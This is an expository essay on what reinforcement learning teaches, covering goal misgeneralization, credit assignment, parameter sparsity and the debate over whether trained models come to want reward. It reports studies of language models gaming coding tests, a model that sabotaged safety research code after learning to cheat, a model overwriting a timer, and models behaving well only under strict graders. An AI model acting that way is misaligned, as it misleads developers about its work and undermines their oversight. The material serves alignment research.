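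Complete randomisation isn't necessary either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. Agents that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze needed more variation. They kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

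Two visual cues can compete in the same way. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. In the 102 trials where the red line did not block the way, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Colour evidently had more influence than shape. The experiment did not measure the strength of either cue beforehand, so saying that the stronger cue won would only redescribe the result.

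An agent can also learn to pursue something that gives no reward itself but leads to reward. In another maze, agents needed keys to open chests, and only opening a chest gave a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key was useful. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Sometimes they tried to reach the pictures of collected keys in a corner of the screen. Temporal-difference errors are a plausible explanation. If the critic has learned that having a key usually leads to reward, its estimate jumps when the agent picks one up, and the resulting positive error reinforces the pickup before any chest opens.

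### What the critic and the policy learned

CoinRun also shows that the same rewards can teach the policy and its critic different things. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had learned to predict reward from the end of the level.

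The team then replaced the solid end wall with one that the agent could pass through. The critic gave its highest values when the agent was just in front of the wall, where the coin had been in training. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. If the policy had shared the critic's target, the agent would have stopped in front of the wall or turned back.

The two networks shared most of their layers and were trained on the same rewards, but with different gradients. The rule "move right" is enough to choose the next action almost everywhere in a level, but predicting the return also requires some information about how close the end is. This explanation fits the result, though the experiment doesn't establish it. The result does show that a critic's estimates can be a poor guide to what the policy pursues.

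### Actions that merely came before the reward

An update can also strengthen actions that did not help earn the reward, such as a useless line before a correct answer. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) describes this as treating correlation with reward as causation. These mistakes cancel on average, but that may take a very large number of rollouts when delays are long and rewards are noisy.

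Hindsight credit assignment estimates how much an action contributed to an outcome. It compares how often the policy takes an action with how often it turns out to have taken that action when the outcome occurs. In the form used by Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, the contribution is:

contribution = p(action, given the situation and the later reward) / p(action, given the situation) − 1

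Suppose a person takes an umbrella on 50% of all days and on 80% of the days they stay dry. The umbrella's contribution to staying dry is 0.8/0.5 − 1 = +0.6. If they wear red socks on 30% of all days and on 30% of the dry days, the socks contribute 0.3/0.3 − 1 = 0. The method weights updates by these contributions and can also update actions the policy did not take.

The first version of the method looked back from a later situation rather than from the reward specifically. This fails when the situation contains a full record of the earlier actions. The final situation then reveals every action, so every action seems essential for reaching it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the method reduces to REINFORCE if each sequence of actions leads to a different situation. A language model meets this condition because its situation is the prompt plus every token it has written. Their method,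 COCOA, looks back from the reward, which different sequences can share.

COCOA still treats the reward that immediately follows an action as REINFORCE does. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that this adds a lot of noise, and applies hindsight to immediate rewards too. In one test, two actions had average rewards of −0.5 and +0.5, with random noise ten times as large. With a perfect hindsight model, this change cut the variance of the gradient estimates from 5.99 to 0.11. When noise produces a reward of 6, for example, either action could have earned it, so the new method spreads the credit over both and the effects nearly cancel.

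Learned hindsight models are less reliable. Ramesh and colleagues built a game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling fruit, but the paddle may freeze long before the fruit lands. When it froze after four steps and each later step brought a random reward of +1.5 or −1.5, an ordinary actor-critic method almost completely failed, while their new method learned well. When the random rewards were only ±0.5, the actor-critic method was the best at nearly every delay. The actor-critic method also did far better than the new method on Lunar Lander, where useful rewards closely follow actions. The hindsight model has to keep relearning as the policy changes. Alipov and colleagues found that a straightforward deep-network version made hardly any progress on Atari games until they modified it.

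Assigning credit to actions more accurately would not have solved the problem in CoinRun. Going right did cause the agent to reach the coin, so a perfect hindsight model would have given that action full credit. The update would still have divided that credit between the coin and the right side according to how much each influenced the choice.

### Similar rewards, different lessons

The same ambiguity arises in language models, which can produce the same rewarded answer for different reasons. Azarbal and colleagues examined this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a study of reward hacking, as specification gaming is usually called in work on language models. They gave a model coding tasks with a system prompt that encouraged it to game the tests, and discarded every response that did so. They then removed that prompt and fine-tuned the model on the remaining responses.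 The trained model gamed the tests more often than before, although every training example had an honest outcome.

Azarbal and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning the model wrote before its answers. The encouraging prompt made the model dwell on gaming the tests in its reasoning, even when it went on to give an honest solution. Training on a response raises the probability of all its tokens, including the reasoning. A filter that checks only the outcome cannot remove the reasoning about cheating that came before an honest solution.

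The responses may also have carried subtler traces of the encouraging prompt, such as a writing style that the model associates with gaming. Because the model produced the responses under that prompt rather than the neutral one, the training was not an ordinary policy gradient. Sampling under the neutral prompt would have produced much less of this reasoning. The experiment shows that a model can learn bad lessons even when the outcomes are correct, but it doesn't establish how often ordinary reinforcement learning teaches them.

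In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported a study that used reinforcement learning. They began with a pretrained model and taught it about ways to cheat on coding tests, either through additional training documents or through its prompt. One way is to end the program early with a code that signals success, so that the tests never run. They then trained the model on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, chosen because such cheating was possible on them. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training, its rate of unrelated misconduct in tests rose sharply.

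When asked to work on code for a safety research project, the model tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. The training had not rewarded this misconduct. Further training on ordinary chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but the misconduct persisted in tasks where it acted more independently.

A one-line change to the training prompt, saying that gaming the tests was acceptable, reduced the model's final misconduct on the other tests by 75% to 90%, even though the model still learned to cheat more than 99% of the time. The cheating and the rewards were nearly the same with or without the change, so the reward alone can't explain what the model learned.

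MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its pretraining text to associate cheating with other kinds of bad conduct. If so, reinforcing forbidden cheating would also strengthen the internal features behind that conduct, while permitted cheating would draw more on features for following instructions. In the inner-product formula, the gradient for forbidden cheating would overlap more with the gradient for sabotage than the gradient for permitted cheating would. This account is plausible, but behavioural tests do not measure the gradients.

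A simpler possibility is that the prompt served as an additional cue. The model may have learned "cheat when told it is allowed", and the later tests did not include that permission. Both processes may have contributed. The difference matters because a model that has learned a conditional rule might misbehave again whenever something resembling that permission appears.

### Why asking for a bad habit can weaken it

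Two papers from October 2025, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, studied the same technique in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate given responses. Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When the training prompt stated that the model always speaks Spanish, the trained model later answered in capitals without that prompt, but still mostly in English. Wichers and colleagues trained models on responses whose code worked only on the tests shown, and added an instruction asking for that kind of code. When later prompted without the instruction, these models were less likely to write such code than models trained on the same responses with ordinary prompts.

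The two-cue example shows how this could happen. Let the cues be "a coding task" and "permission to cheat", each with a strength of 1, and suppose that training continues until the logit for cheating is 4. If the training prompts don't include the permission, the weight on the coding task has to reach 4, and the model cheats on 98% of coding tasks. If they do include it and both weights start at 0, each weight rises to 2, and the model cheats 88% of the time once the permission is removed. If the model already followed such permissions before training, with a starting weight of 3 on that cue, the logit has to rise by only 1. Each weight then rises by 0.5, and the model cheats 62% of the time without permission.

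The calculation predicts that an instruction works better if it already makes the model produce the unwanted behaviour before training, and Wichers and colleagues found this pattern across their experiments. Tan and colleagues give a related explanation, that a prompt which makes a trait less surprising leaves less pressure to change the model in general. The log-probability gradient also shrinks as a response becomes less surprising. With two possible responses, the gradient with respect to the logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the response's probability, so it is one-eighth as large when p is 0.9 as when p is 0.2.

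### How many parameters change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared each parameter of published language models before and after training. The models were trained with seven algorithms, some of which learn from fixed pairs of better and worse answers and don't sample from the policy. These algorithms left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the parameters unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning.

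The changes were spread over nearly all layers and were close to full rank, so they could not be reduced to a few patterns repeated across each weight matrix. To test whether training only the changed parameters was enough, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs from the start with every other parameter frozen. The resulting models did as well as the originals or slightly better. In one case, accuracy on a set of maths problems was 72.2%, compared with 69.8% for the original.

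Rounding explains much of why reinforcement learning seems to change only a small part of a network. Language models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found that gradients reach most parameters, but that rounding erases changes smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.5, this threshold is about 0.002. If each step moves the weight by 0.000001, the stored value changes only after about 2,000 steps in the same direction. Training programs usually keep a more precise copy of the weights, where such small steps can build up.

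The measured share of unchanged weights also depends on how changes are counted. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Near 0.001, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.000008 apart, so this method could miss a real change. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test that scales with the size of the weight and found lower shares of unchanged weights in a more recent set of models.

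| Study | Unchanged after reinforcement learning | Unchanged after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | 68.5–96.0% | 6–15% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 36–92% | 0.6–19% |

When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) and Mukherjee and colleagues both observed that the share of unchanged parameters also falls as training continues. The claim that only 5% to 30% of the parameters change therefore describes certain stored models, not a general law of reinforcement learning.

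### Where the visible changes fall

Rounding doesn't explain why different training runs change many of the same parameters. The overlap is moderate but larger than chance would produce. In an experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues, two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed parameters, compared with 37% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. In one layer, about 58% of the parameters that changed in either of two models had changed in both, compared with roughly 43% expected by chance.

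Zhu and colleagues attribute the location of the changes to the structure of the pretrained model. They rearranged the internal coordinates of two layers without changing the model's outputs, then trained it. In those layers, the overlap between the weights that changed and those that changed in an ordinary run fell to chance, while it stayed high in the other layers. This is strong evidence that the arrangement of the pretrained weights helps determine where the changes appear. Some of the effect may still come from rounding, since changes to smaller weights are less likely to be rounded away, and Zhu and colleagues found that changes favour small weights.

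They also found that reinforcement learning tends to avoid principal weights, which correspond to the largest entries in a simplified version of each weight matrix that keeps only its strongest patterns. Training only these weights slowed learning and gave worse results. Training the other weights along with those with small values, together about 70% of the total, closely matched ordinary training.

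How many parameters change appears to depend more on the training data than on whether the method counts as reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised training on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of its parameters unchanged, while a preference-based method trained on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. A model needs only small changes to make its own answers more likely, because it already gives them a reasonable probability. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, barely affected the share of unchanged parameters, which was 69.8% with them and 68.8% without.

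### How far behaviour moves

The number of parameters an update changes is a poor measure of how much the model's behaviour has changed. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measure that predicts forgetting, the loss of old skills during training on a new task. The KL divergence between the original and the trained policy, measured on the new task, predicted it consistently, while the size of the weight changes, their sparsity and the rank of the gradient did not.

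Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a larger model on a robot task. For each task, they compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning over many settings. GRPO had no KL penalty, and its reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with GRPO kept their old skills almost intact, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost much more. KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and for 96% in a small image-recognition experiment.

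Shenfeld and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning is biased toward the solution closest to the original policy. In the earlier example, the two correct answers start at 50% and 30%. Among policies that are always correct, the closest one keeps their ratio, giving 62.5% and 37.5%, with a KL divergence of 0.22. Supervised training on examples that always use the second answer would raise that answer to 100%, with a divergence of 1.20.

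The ordinary policy gradient does not quite reach the closest solution. It brought the answers to about 83% and 17%, a divergence of about 0.3. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always find the closest policy, though the word "prefers" could suggest that it does. In the small image experiment, where the closest correct policy could be calculated, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on labels drawn from that policy. This supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

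Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that could explain the gap. It learns from the model's own samples, and it makes wrong answers less likely. Lambert describes how Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately. Methods that used the model's own samples stayed close to the original policy whether or not they made wrong answers less likely, so the source of the samples seems to explain the gap. Supervised fine-tuning on responses from a model already trained with reinforcement learning caused as little forgetting as the reinforcement learning had.

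The average KL divergence can be small even after an important change. Suppose training raises the probability of a harmful action from 1% to 99%, but only on one prompt in a thousand. The KL divergence is 4.5 on that prompt but only 0.0045 when averaged over all prompts.

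## Does the learner come to want reward?

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a trained system will not come to want reward above all else. It seems natural to expect otherwise, because a positive prediction error strengthens whatever influenced the chosen action, including cues that merely accompanied the reward, and reward itself was there every time.

He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it earns a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Such an agent would rather get the reward of eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza without the reward. The definition is about choices, so an agent can meet it without containing any representation of reward.

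### Turner's argument

In Turner's first example, a person goes for pizza with friends after work and takes a bite. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and credit assignment makes the thoughts that led to the bite more likely to recur in similar situations. The person may have been thinking that it would be fun to see friends, or that the pizza shop was nearby, and neither thought is about reward. If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the bite would have strengthened that thought and made the person slightly more motivated by reward.

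Turner's second example is a robot that puts trash in a can. A human presses a button each time it succeeds, and the button triggers an update. While the robot works, its network is probably processing the trash and the can, so the updates strengthen rules such as grabbing trash that appears in the centre of view. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates. Turner argues that this knowledge alone gives it no reason to want button presses, because no update has strengthened a motive to seek them.

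The argument has four premises:

1. An update strengthens the computations that produced the rewarded behaviour.
2. It can strengthen a motive directed at reward only if that motive already influences behaviour.
3. Early in training, other motives produce the rewarded behaviour.
4. Once established, those motives resist replacement.

Turner concludes that reward will not be the trained system's primary goal, though he expects generally intelligent systems to care about it to a lesser degree.

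He also views reward as a tool for shaping a network, not a statement of what is best. Designers often reward intermediate steps, such as moving towards the trash, that they don't value in themselves. This is a separate claim, since it could be true even of a system that did come to want reward.

### Can an update build a new motive?

The first version of the essay said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022, Turner added a note that this "is not true in general" and rewrote the essay to say that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. A reader had pointed out that a language model starts as random numbers and still comes to process the meanings of words, which would be hard to explain if updates could only strengthen what was already there.

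A small calculation shows how far the second premise holds. A motive directed at reward requires at least two connections, one with weight w from the situation to a unit that represents "this will earn reward", and one with weight v from that unit to the action. If the input is 1 and each unit passes on its weighted input unchanged, the motive adds w × v to the action's logit. By the rule for single weights, the change in v is proportional to w, and the change in w is proportional to v.

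If both weights are exactly 0, neither changes. If w = 1 and v = 0, the network represents reward but the representation has no effect on its output, and the first rewarded action still raises v. The second premise is therefore too strong, because an update can make a representation start to affect the output, as long as the representation is active at the time.

Real networks start with small random weights, so even a very weak motive can grow, but slowly. If the push from the reward stays constant, we can choose the unit of time so that each weight grows at a rate equal to the other weight. The motive then takes 4.6 units of time to add 1 to the logit if it starts from w = v = 0.01, but only 0.72 if it starts from w = 1 and v = 0.

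Turner replied to the reader that updates favour the features a policy needs for its decisions. A network that learns to turn right when the exit is on the right has to distinguish exits from walls, but it doesn't have to represent a number stored in the training computer. This argument is convincing for a maze, where the walls and the exit determine the best action. It is less convincing when the reward depends on a grader's quirks, because representing those quirks would then improve the policy's choices.

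### Models that already know about reward

In 2022, Turner defended the third premise with a comparison. Suppose the robot puts trash away in a blue room. Nobody expects it to start out thinking "if I put the trash away, the wall will be blue". Turner argued that there is no more reason to expect it to start out thinking "if I put the trash away, I will get reward", because its network begins with no concepts.

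Language models are different because they have processed a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, which makes w large in the calculation above. Turner admitted in the essay that he hadn't analysed this case. In 2025 he withdrew the argument as it applied to language models and conceded that training from human feedback may well reinforce thoughts about reward.

He gives two more reasons why he now thinks reward optimizers are more likely than he did in 2022. First, pretraining text contains the stereotype that clever AIs pursue reward, and a model that represents itself as a clever AI may act accordingly. Second, language models are easier to steer than he expected, so a developer could perhaps create a reward optimizer just by telling the model to prioritise reward. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce one on its own.

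A pretrained model's knowledge of reward removes an obstacle to reward-directed motives but doesn't show that they take over, since a model can know about something without wanting it. Training makes thoughts about reward more likely only if they occur during the rollouts and lead to better results than other thoughts. Suppose 5% of a model's rollouts include reasoning about what the grader will accept, and the rest include only reasoning about the task. If both kinds succeed 80% of the time, both have an average advantage of 0, and the average update favours neither.

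If reasoning about the grader succeeds 90% of the time instead, the average reward is 0.805. Reasoning about the grader has an advantage of +0.095, and reasoning about the task has an advantage of −0.005. Under the replicator equation, the share of reasoning about the grader would rise from 5% to 50% in about 29 units of training time. The answer therefore depends on how often reasoning about the grader earns more reward than reasoning about the task, which will differ between a well-checked mathematics problem and a program with three weak tests.

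### What long and varied training favours

The update rule gives some support to the fourth premise. Once motives aimed at the task earn nearly all the available reward, little prediction error remains to strengthen other motives. This is why a newly added coin cue gained weight so slowly in an agent that had already learned to go right. When two motives earn equal reward, the ordinary policy gradient tends to widen the lead of whichever started stronger. A sufficiently capable agent might also deliberately avoid experiences that would change its motives.

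Training on varied tasks, however, may make a learner more likely to want reward. Turner himself raises the possibility that when a system is trained on many tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, motives specific to one task grow stronger only during that task, while thoughts about reward can grow stronger during all of them.

Suppose there are ten tasks, each with its own cue, plus a general cue present in all ten. Every weight starts at 0, and the agent trains on each task equally often. The general cue's weight grows ten times as fast as any other. By the time the logit for the rewarded behaviour reaches 4 in every task, the general cue contributes 3.64 and each task's own cue 0.36. In a new task, the general cue alone would make the agent behave that way 97% of the time.

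The calculation favours whatever the tasks have in common, which could equally be "do what the grader rewards", "do what the instructions ask" or "do what the user would want". Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that one simple goal that applies in every context may have an advantage, either because more situations reinforce it or because training tends towards simple solutions. But reward is only one such goal, and a model might instead want a high return for each individual action, or want developers to deploy it.

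These goals are hard to tell apart using the training record. If the only reward comes at the end of a response, a model that wanted reward for the whole response would behave the same as one that wanted a high return for each token. A model that wanted to be deployed would also behave the same way, except where giving up some reward improved its chances of deployment. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that any of these motives will arise.

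### Planners, and policies that learn within an episode

In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting his argument to model-free policy gradients, such as REINFORCE and PPO. "Model-free" means that the algorithm doesn't use a model of the environment to predict the results of its actions. The argument therefore doesn't cover an agent that predicts the reward of each plan and picks the plan with the highest, which pursues predicted reward by design. Turner accepts that this is true of AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. He doubts that any practical training method approaches AIXI in the limit.

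Most practical planners fall in between. *Reward Function Design* points out that actor-critic systems usually score elaborate plans with the learned value function, not the true reward function. Training makes the two agree in familiar situations, but they can differ in unfamiliar ones. Such a planner would pursue whatever its critic had learned to assign high value to, which in CoinRun was the end of the level.

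A model-free policy can also become part of a system that optimizes reward. In best-of-n sampling, a program samples several answers from a language model, such as 16, and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The program searches for a high-scoring answer even if nothing inside the language model does.

A policy that learns while it runs is a harder case for Turner. A critic of the essay describes a choice between two levers, only one of which gives reward. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever, and if the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left until further training changes its parameters. The critic contrasts this with a recurrent network, which has a memory, receives its past rewards as input, and trains on a task in which the reward sometimes moves between levers. After a few failures, this network switches levers even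 though its parameters stay fixed.

Probability theory determines how many failures the network should wait for before switching levers. Suppose the better lever gives a reward 70% of the time and the worse one 30%, and there is a 5% chance that they have just swapped. Each failure on the usual lever multiplies the odds of a swap by 0.7/0.3. Three failures in a row raise the odds from 0.05 to 0.67, and a fourth raises them to 1.56, which makes switching the better choice. Policy-gradient training, which is model-free, can produce a network that approximates this calculation and so adjusts its behaviour to reward.

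This refutes any claim that model-free training can produce only fixed habits. It is less clear that the network wants reward in Turner's sense. His test puts reward in conflict with the task, but in this game getting the reward is the whole task. The network may use past rewards only as information about which lever works. A language model that runs tests, reads the results and revises its program is in a similar position, except that its reward and its task can conflict, because a program can pass the tests without working.

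### The argument from selection

Many people expect reward optimizers simply because training raises reward. A system that understands its situation well will earn at least as much by choosing whatever it expects to earn reward as by trying to do the task, and it will earn more whenever the grader makes a mistake. Over time, training should favour the system that aims at reward. One critic of Turner added that if one model earns more reward than another, that alone is a strong reason to expect training to find the higher-earning model.

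Turner replies that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things, because all three earn the same reward.

The reply holds only if the reward always matches the intended task. Suppose the tests used to grade a program are faulty on 2% of the training tasks, where they fail a correct answer and pass some wrong one. A policy that always does the task earns an average reward of 0.98, while one that anticipates the grader earns 1, so training can favor the second motive. Turner's critics regard this as the normal case, since hardly any reward matches the intended task perfectly.

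Even so, a policy could earn the missing 0.02 without a general desire for reward. It could do the task as usual and add a habit for each kind of faulty test, which would also earn 1. Redwood Research calls such a collection of motives a kludge. A kludge is probably easier to learn when there is only one kind of fault. With hundreds of kinds, it needs a separate habit for each, whereas a policy that works out what the grader accepts can handle a new kind at the first attempt. The selection argument therefore gets stronger as models become more capable and training tasks become more varied and less carefully checked.

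Selection also happens outside the update rule. Developers compare algorithms and trained models and keep the ones that score well. This is a kind of hill climbing over whole models, and what it selects for is ambiguous in the same way.

### The analogy with evolution

Turner's best-known reply is that the selection argument would wrongly predict that humans pursue genetic fitness. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, roughly success in passing on one's genes, both directly and through relatives. Yet it produced people who care about friends, food and music, and who rarely try to maximize the number of their descendants. So selecting for something does not in general produce a mind that pursues it.

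This works as a counterexample to a universal rule, but it is weaker evidence of how likely the outcome is in machine learning. Critics note that many people have a fairly strong desire for healthy, successful grandchildren, and that further selection would presumably strengthen it. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to work on, whereas a pretrained language model already has a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. Turner's concession about pretraining therefore also weakens his analogy.

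He also appeals to learning within a single human life. People learn partly from reward, but most of them value their friends and families more than the reward signal in their brains. The critics answer that the brain does much besides reinforcement learning, and that these other processes may explain why people want things other than reward.

The pizza example is awkward for Turner. In a footnote, he guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure were the reward, they would be acting as reward optimizers, at least about pizza. Turner doubts that pleasure and the brain's prediction error are the same thing. He may be right, but that doubt makes human behaviour uncertain evidence for either side.

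### What convergence theorems leave open

Textbooks contain theorems stating that certain algorithms eventually reach a policy with the highest possible expected reward. Turner argues that these theorems don't refute his view, because they rest on conditions no real agent meets.

He uses value iteration as an example. This method keeps a table of estimated values and repeatedly updates each situation's value from the values of the situations it can lead to. Suppose a drug six steps away gives a reward of 100, the best alternative gives 10 immediately, and g = 0.9. The drug's value spreads back one step with each pass through the table. When it reaches the present situation, it has shrunk to 100 × 0.9⁶, or about 53. This is still more than 10, so the best policy is to go and get the drug.

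Value iteration can do this because it has a complete description of the environment, whereas a policy-gradient learner has only its own rollouts. If it takes each of the six necessary steps with a probability of 10%, it completes the journey about once in a million attempts, and until then no update reinforces going. Convergence theorems for learners of this kind typically assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. An agent in the real world cannot do that, because some actions would destroy it and it may sensibly refuse others, such as taking an addictive drug. Even when the guarantee holds, convergence may be too slow to be useful, as in the earlier simulation that took millions of updates to find the best action.

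Turner is right that these theorems don't show that trained systems will want reward, but they don't support the opposite conclusion either. Incomplete exploration explains why an agent would prefer the task to the reward only if doing the task and getting the reward always go together in the situations it does explore. A robot may never press its own reward button, but a language model that writes millions of programs will come across many faulty tests that let it get the reward without doing the task.

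Suppose a theorem did apply and training reached the best possible policy. If the training environment offered a large reward for skipping the task, that policy would skip the task and so would count as a reward optimizer there, whatever its internal workings. If the environment never offered such a choice, a policy that wanted reward and one that wanted the task could both be optimal, and the theorem would not determine which one training reached.

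### Other accounts of what reward is

In the textbook view, the designer chooses a reward to express a goal. The reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximizing the expected total of a numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out to specify exactly which assumptions about goals make this true. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call the hypothesis one of three dogmas that have shaped reinforcement learning, and argue that the field should re-examine them. This debate is about whether a reward can express a given goal. Even if a reward expresses the designer's goal perfectly, the trained policy might still pursue something else.

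Several researchers answered Turner by distinguishing two targets. Reward is the target of the training algorithm, but the policy may have a different target, or none. They found Turner's title misleading because it suggests that there is only one target. Distinguishing the two avoids much confusion, and Turner's prediction then concerns only the policy. How often the two targets will coincide remains an open question.

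Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, recommends thinking of reward as selection rather than as an incentive. Ringer compares training to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding those that do and killing the rest. The usual comparison is to a dog that learns to sit because it likes biscuits, but in Ringer's version there are eventually dogs that sit on command even though no dog ever received a biscuit. Likewise, the reward changes the model's parameters, but the model never receives it.

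Ringer applies this to the common worry that models trained from human feedback will learn to deceive people to get more reward. The worry combines two possibilities. People may mistakenly reward deceptive answers, and the updates then make such answers more likely without the model wanting reward. Or training may produce a model with a goal of its own that correlates with human approval, and the model may deceive people to pursue it. The distinction is useful because checking answers better directly addresses the mistaken rewards but might leave such a goal in place.

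The comparison with breeding fits hill climbing better than policy gradients, which revise a single model and calculate a separate change for each parameter. Ringer also claims it should be obvious that a model will not learn the goal of getting more reward, because it never sees the reward. That doesn't follow, because a model can represent things it never observes directly, such as whether a user will be satisfied next week, and it can guess how a grader will score its answer. Some training environments also show the model its test results or scores.

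In the philosophical paper *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) treats reward as evidence and asks what serves as reward in people and animals. If it is the innate signal from food or sex, then love and science are only means of triggering that signal. If it is the satisfaction of acquired goals, it is hard to explain how people acquired them, since learning already needs a target.

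To solve this, he suggests that the mind tries to estimate a quantity he calls basic value, and that reward signals are evidence about it, much as signals from the retina are evidence about how far away an object is. Basic value need not exist outside the mind, just as one could explain the behaviour of a man who devotes his life to holiness even if nothing in the world is holy. In an earlier forum comment, paul_dfr described ordinary temporal-difference learning as the special case in which the signal is perfectly accurate and the agent knows it.

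Suppose an animal thinks a fruit is equally likely to be nourishing or worthless, and that nourishing fruit tastes sweet 80% of the time and worthless fruit 20%. A sweet taste raises the probability that the fruit is nourishing from 50% to 80%. If the animal could learn that someone had added sweetener, the taste would no longer be evidence, and the probability would return to 50%. A simple temporal-difference learner that counts sweetness as a reward of 1 would raise its estimate of the fruit's value whether or not someone had added sweetener.

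De Font-Reaulx shows that the ordinary update can still learn the right values if the signal is correct on average at each step, because the errors cancel out, as in the earlier slot-machine example. If the signal is misleading on average, as sugar is about health, the estimates settle on the wrong values.

The account is appealing as a description of people, who can want a doughnut less after reading how many calories it contains. It only partly applies to training a neural network. A policy-gradient update uses a mistaken reward exactly as it uses a correct one, and does not use either as evidence of something else. A trained model might still come to regard high scores as signs of good work and disregard a score it knew to be wrong, but an update based on that score would change its parameters anyway.

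### Gaming the task and wanting the signal

Turner says people now use "reward hacking" for two different things. One is specification gaming, such as hardcoding the answers to unit tests. The other is optimizing the reward signal, which means trying to raise the number for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the reward function so that it always returns the highest possible value. Language models often earn reward in ways their designers did not intend. Many people took this as proof that Turner was wrong, but his argument was about optimizing the reward signal, and he thinks almost everything researchers have observed is specification gaming.

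The boundary between reward tampering and specification gaming is not always sharp. In one reported case, a model that had to make a function run faster overwrote the timer so that it showed zero. This is reward tampering if the timer is part of the reward function, but specification gaming if the timer, like a camera, only supplies a measurement to the reward function.

The distinction matters mostly for predicting what the model will do next, since the person who wanted a faster program has a slow one either way. If the model has only a habit of hardcoding answers to visible tests, hiding the tests should stop the hardcoding, and training on repaired tests should weaken the habit. A model that wanted a high score would look for another weakness in the new tests. It might also work carefully whenever it believed a strict grader was watching, so good results on repaired tests would be less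 reassuring.

Many models may fall between these extremes. One reader of Turner's reply suggested that some recent models have a limited drive to "solve the task", including by interfering with the test code. Such a model will try tricks that training never rewarded, yet it might have no interest in a reward counter outside coding. The reader worries that a stronger version of this drive could be dangerous for much the same reasons as a desire for reward.

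A model's written reasoning does not establish whether it wants reward either. A model that writes "To get a higher reward, I should do this" might be talking loosely about doing well, or imitating how AIs talk in the pretraining text. It might also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. Turner argued against only the last of these possibilities.

Turner has stated what would count against his prediction. A system trained by standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that teach it to maximize reward, would have to choose increasing the reward signal over completing the task in more than 70% of cases across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward. This condition makes the prediction easier to defend than the original claim,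 because a model that reliably gave up the task for reward but never tried to influence the signal would be a reward optimizer by his 2022 definition and still not count against the prediction.

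## Evidence on reward-seeking in trained models

Turner and his critics disagree about how often reasoning about reward will help a model get more reward during training, and whether such reasoning will spread before the model learns to do just as well without it. A toy model published in 2026 combines both factors in one equation, and experiments on language models that year tested directly for reward-seeking.

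### When a rare habit spreads

The toy model divides rollouts into those in which the model reasons about reward and those in which it doesn't. If p is the share of rollouts with such reasoning, then:

expected reward = p × (average reward with it) + (1 − p) × (average reward without it)

Suppose a model reasons about reward in 1% of its rollouts, and those rollouts earn an average reward of 0.8, while the others earn 0.4. The expected reward is 0.404, so the rollouts with reasoning about reward get an average prediction error of +0.396, and the others get −0.004. When the model samples reasoning about reward, the update usually makes that reasoning more common.

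In replicator dynamics with fixed rewards, the habit would eventually take over. In the toy model, both averages instead improve with practice. Each quantity also has a learnability, which sets how fast training can change it. The table gives the starting rates if every learnability is 1 and each quantity is the sigmoid of a logit that follows the gradient of expected reward.

| Quantity | Starting value | Rate of change of its logit |
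|---|---|---|
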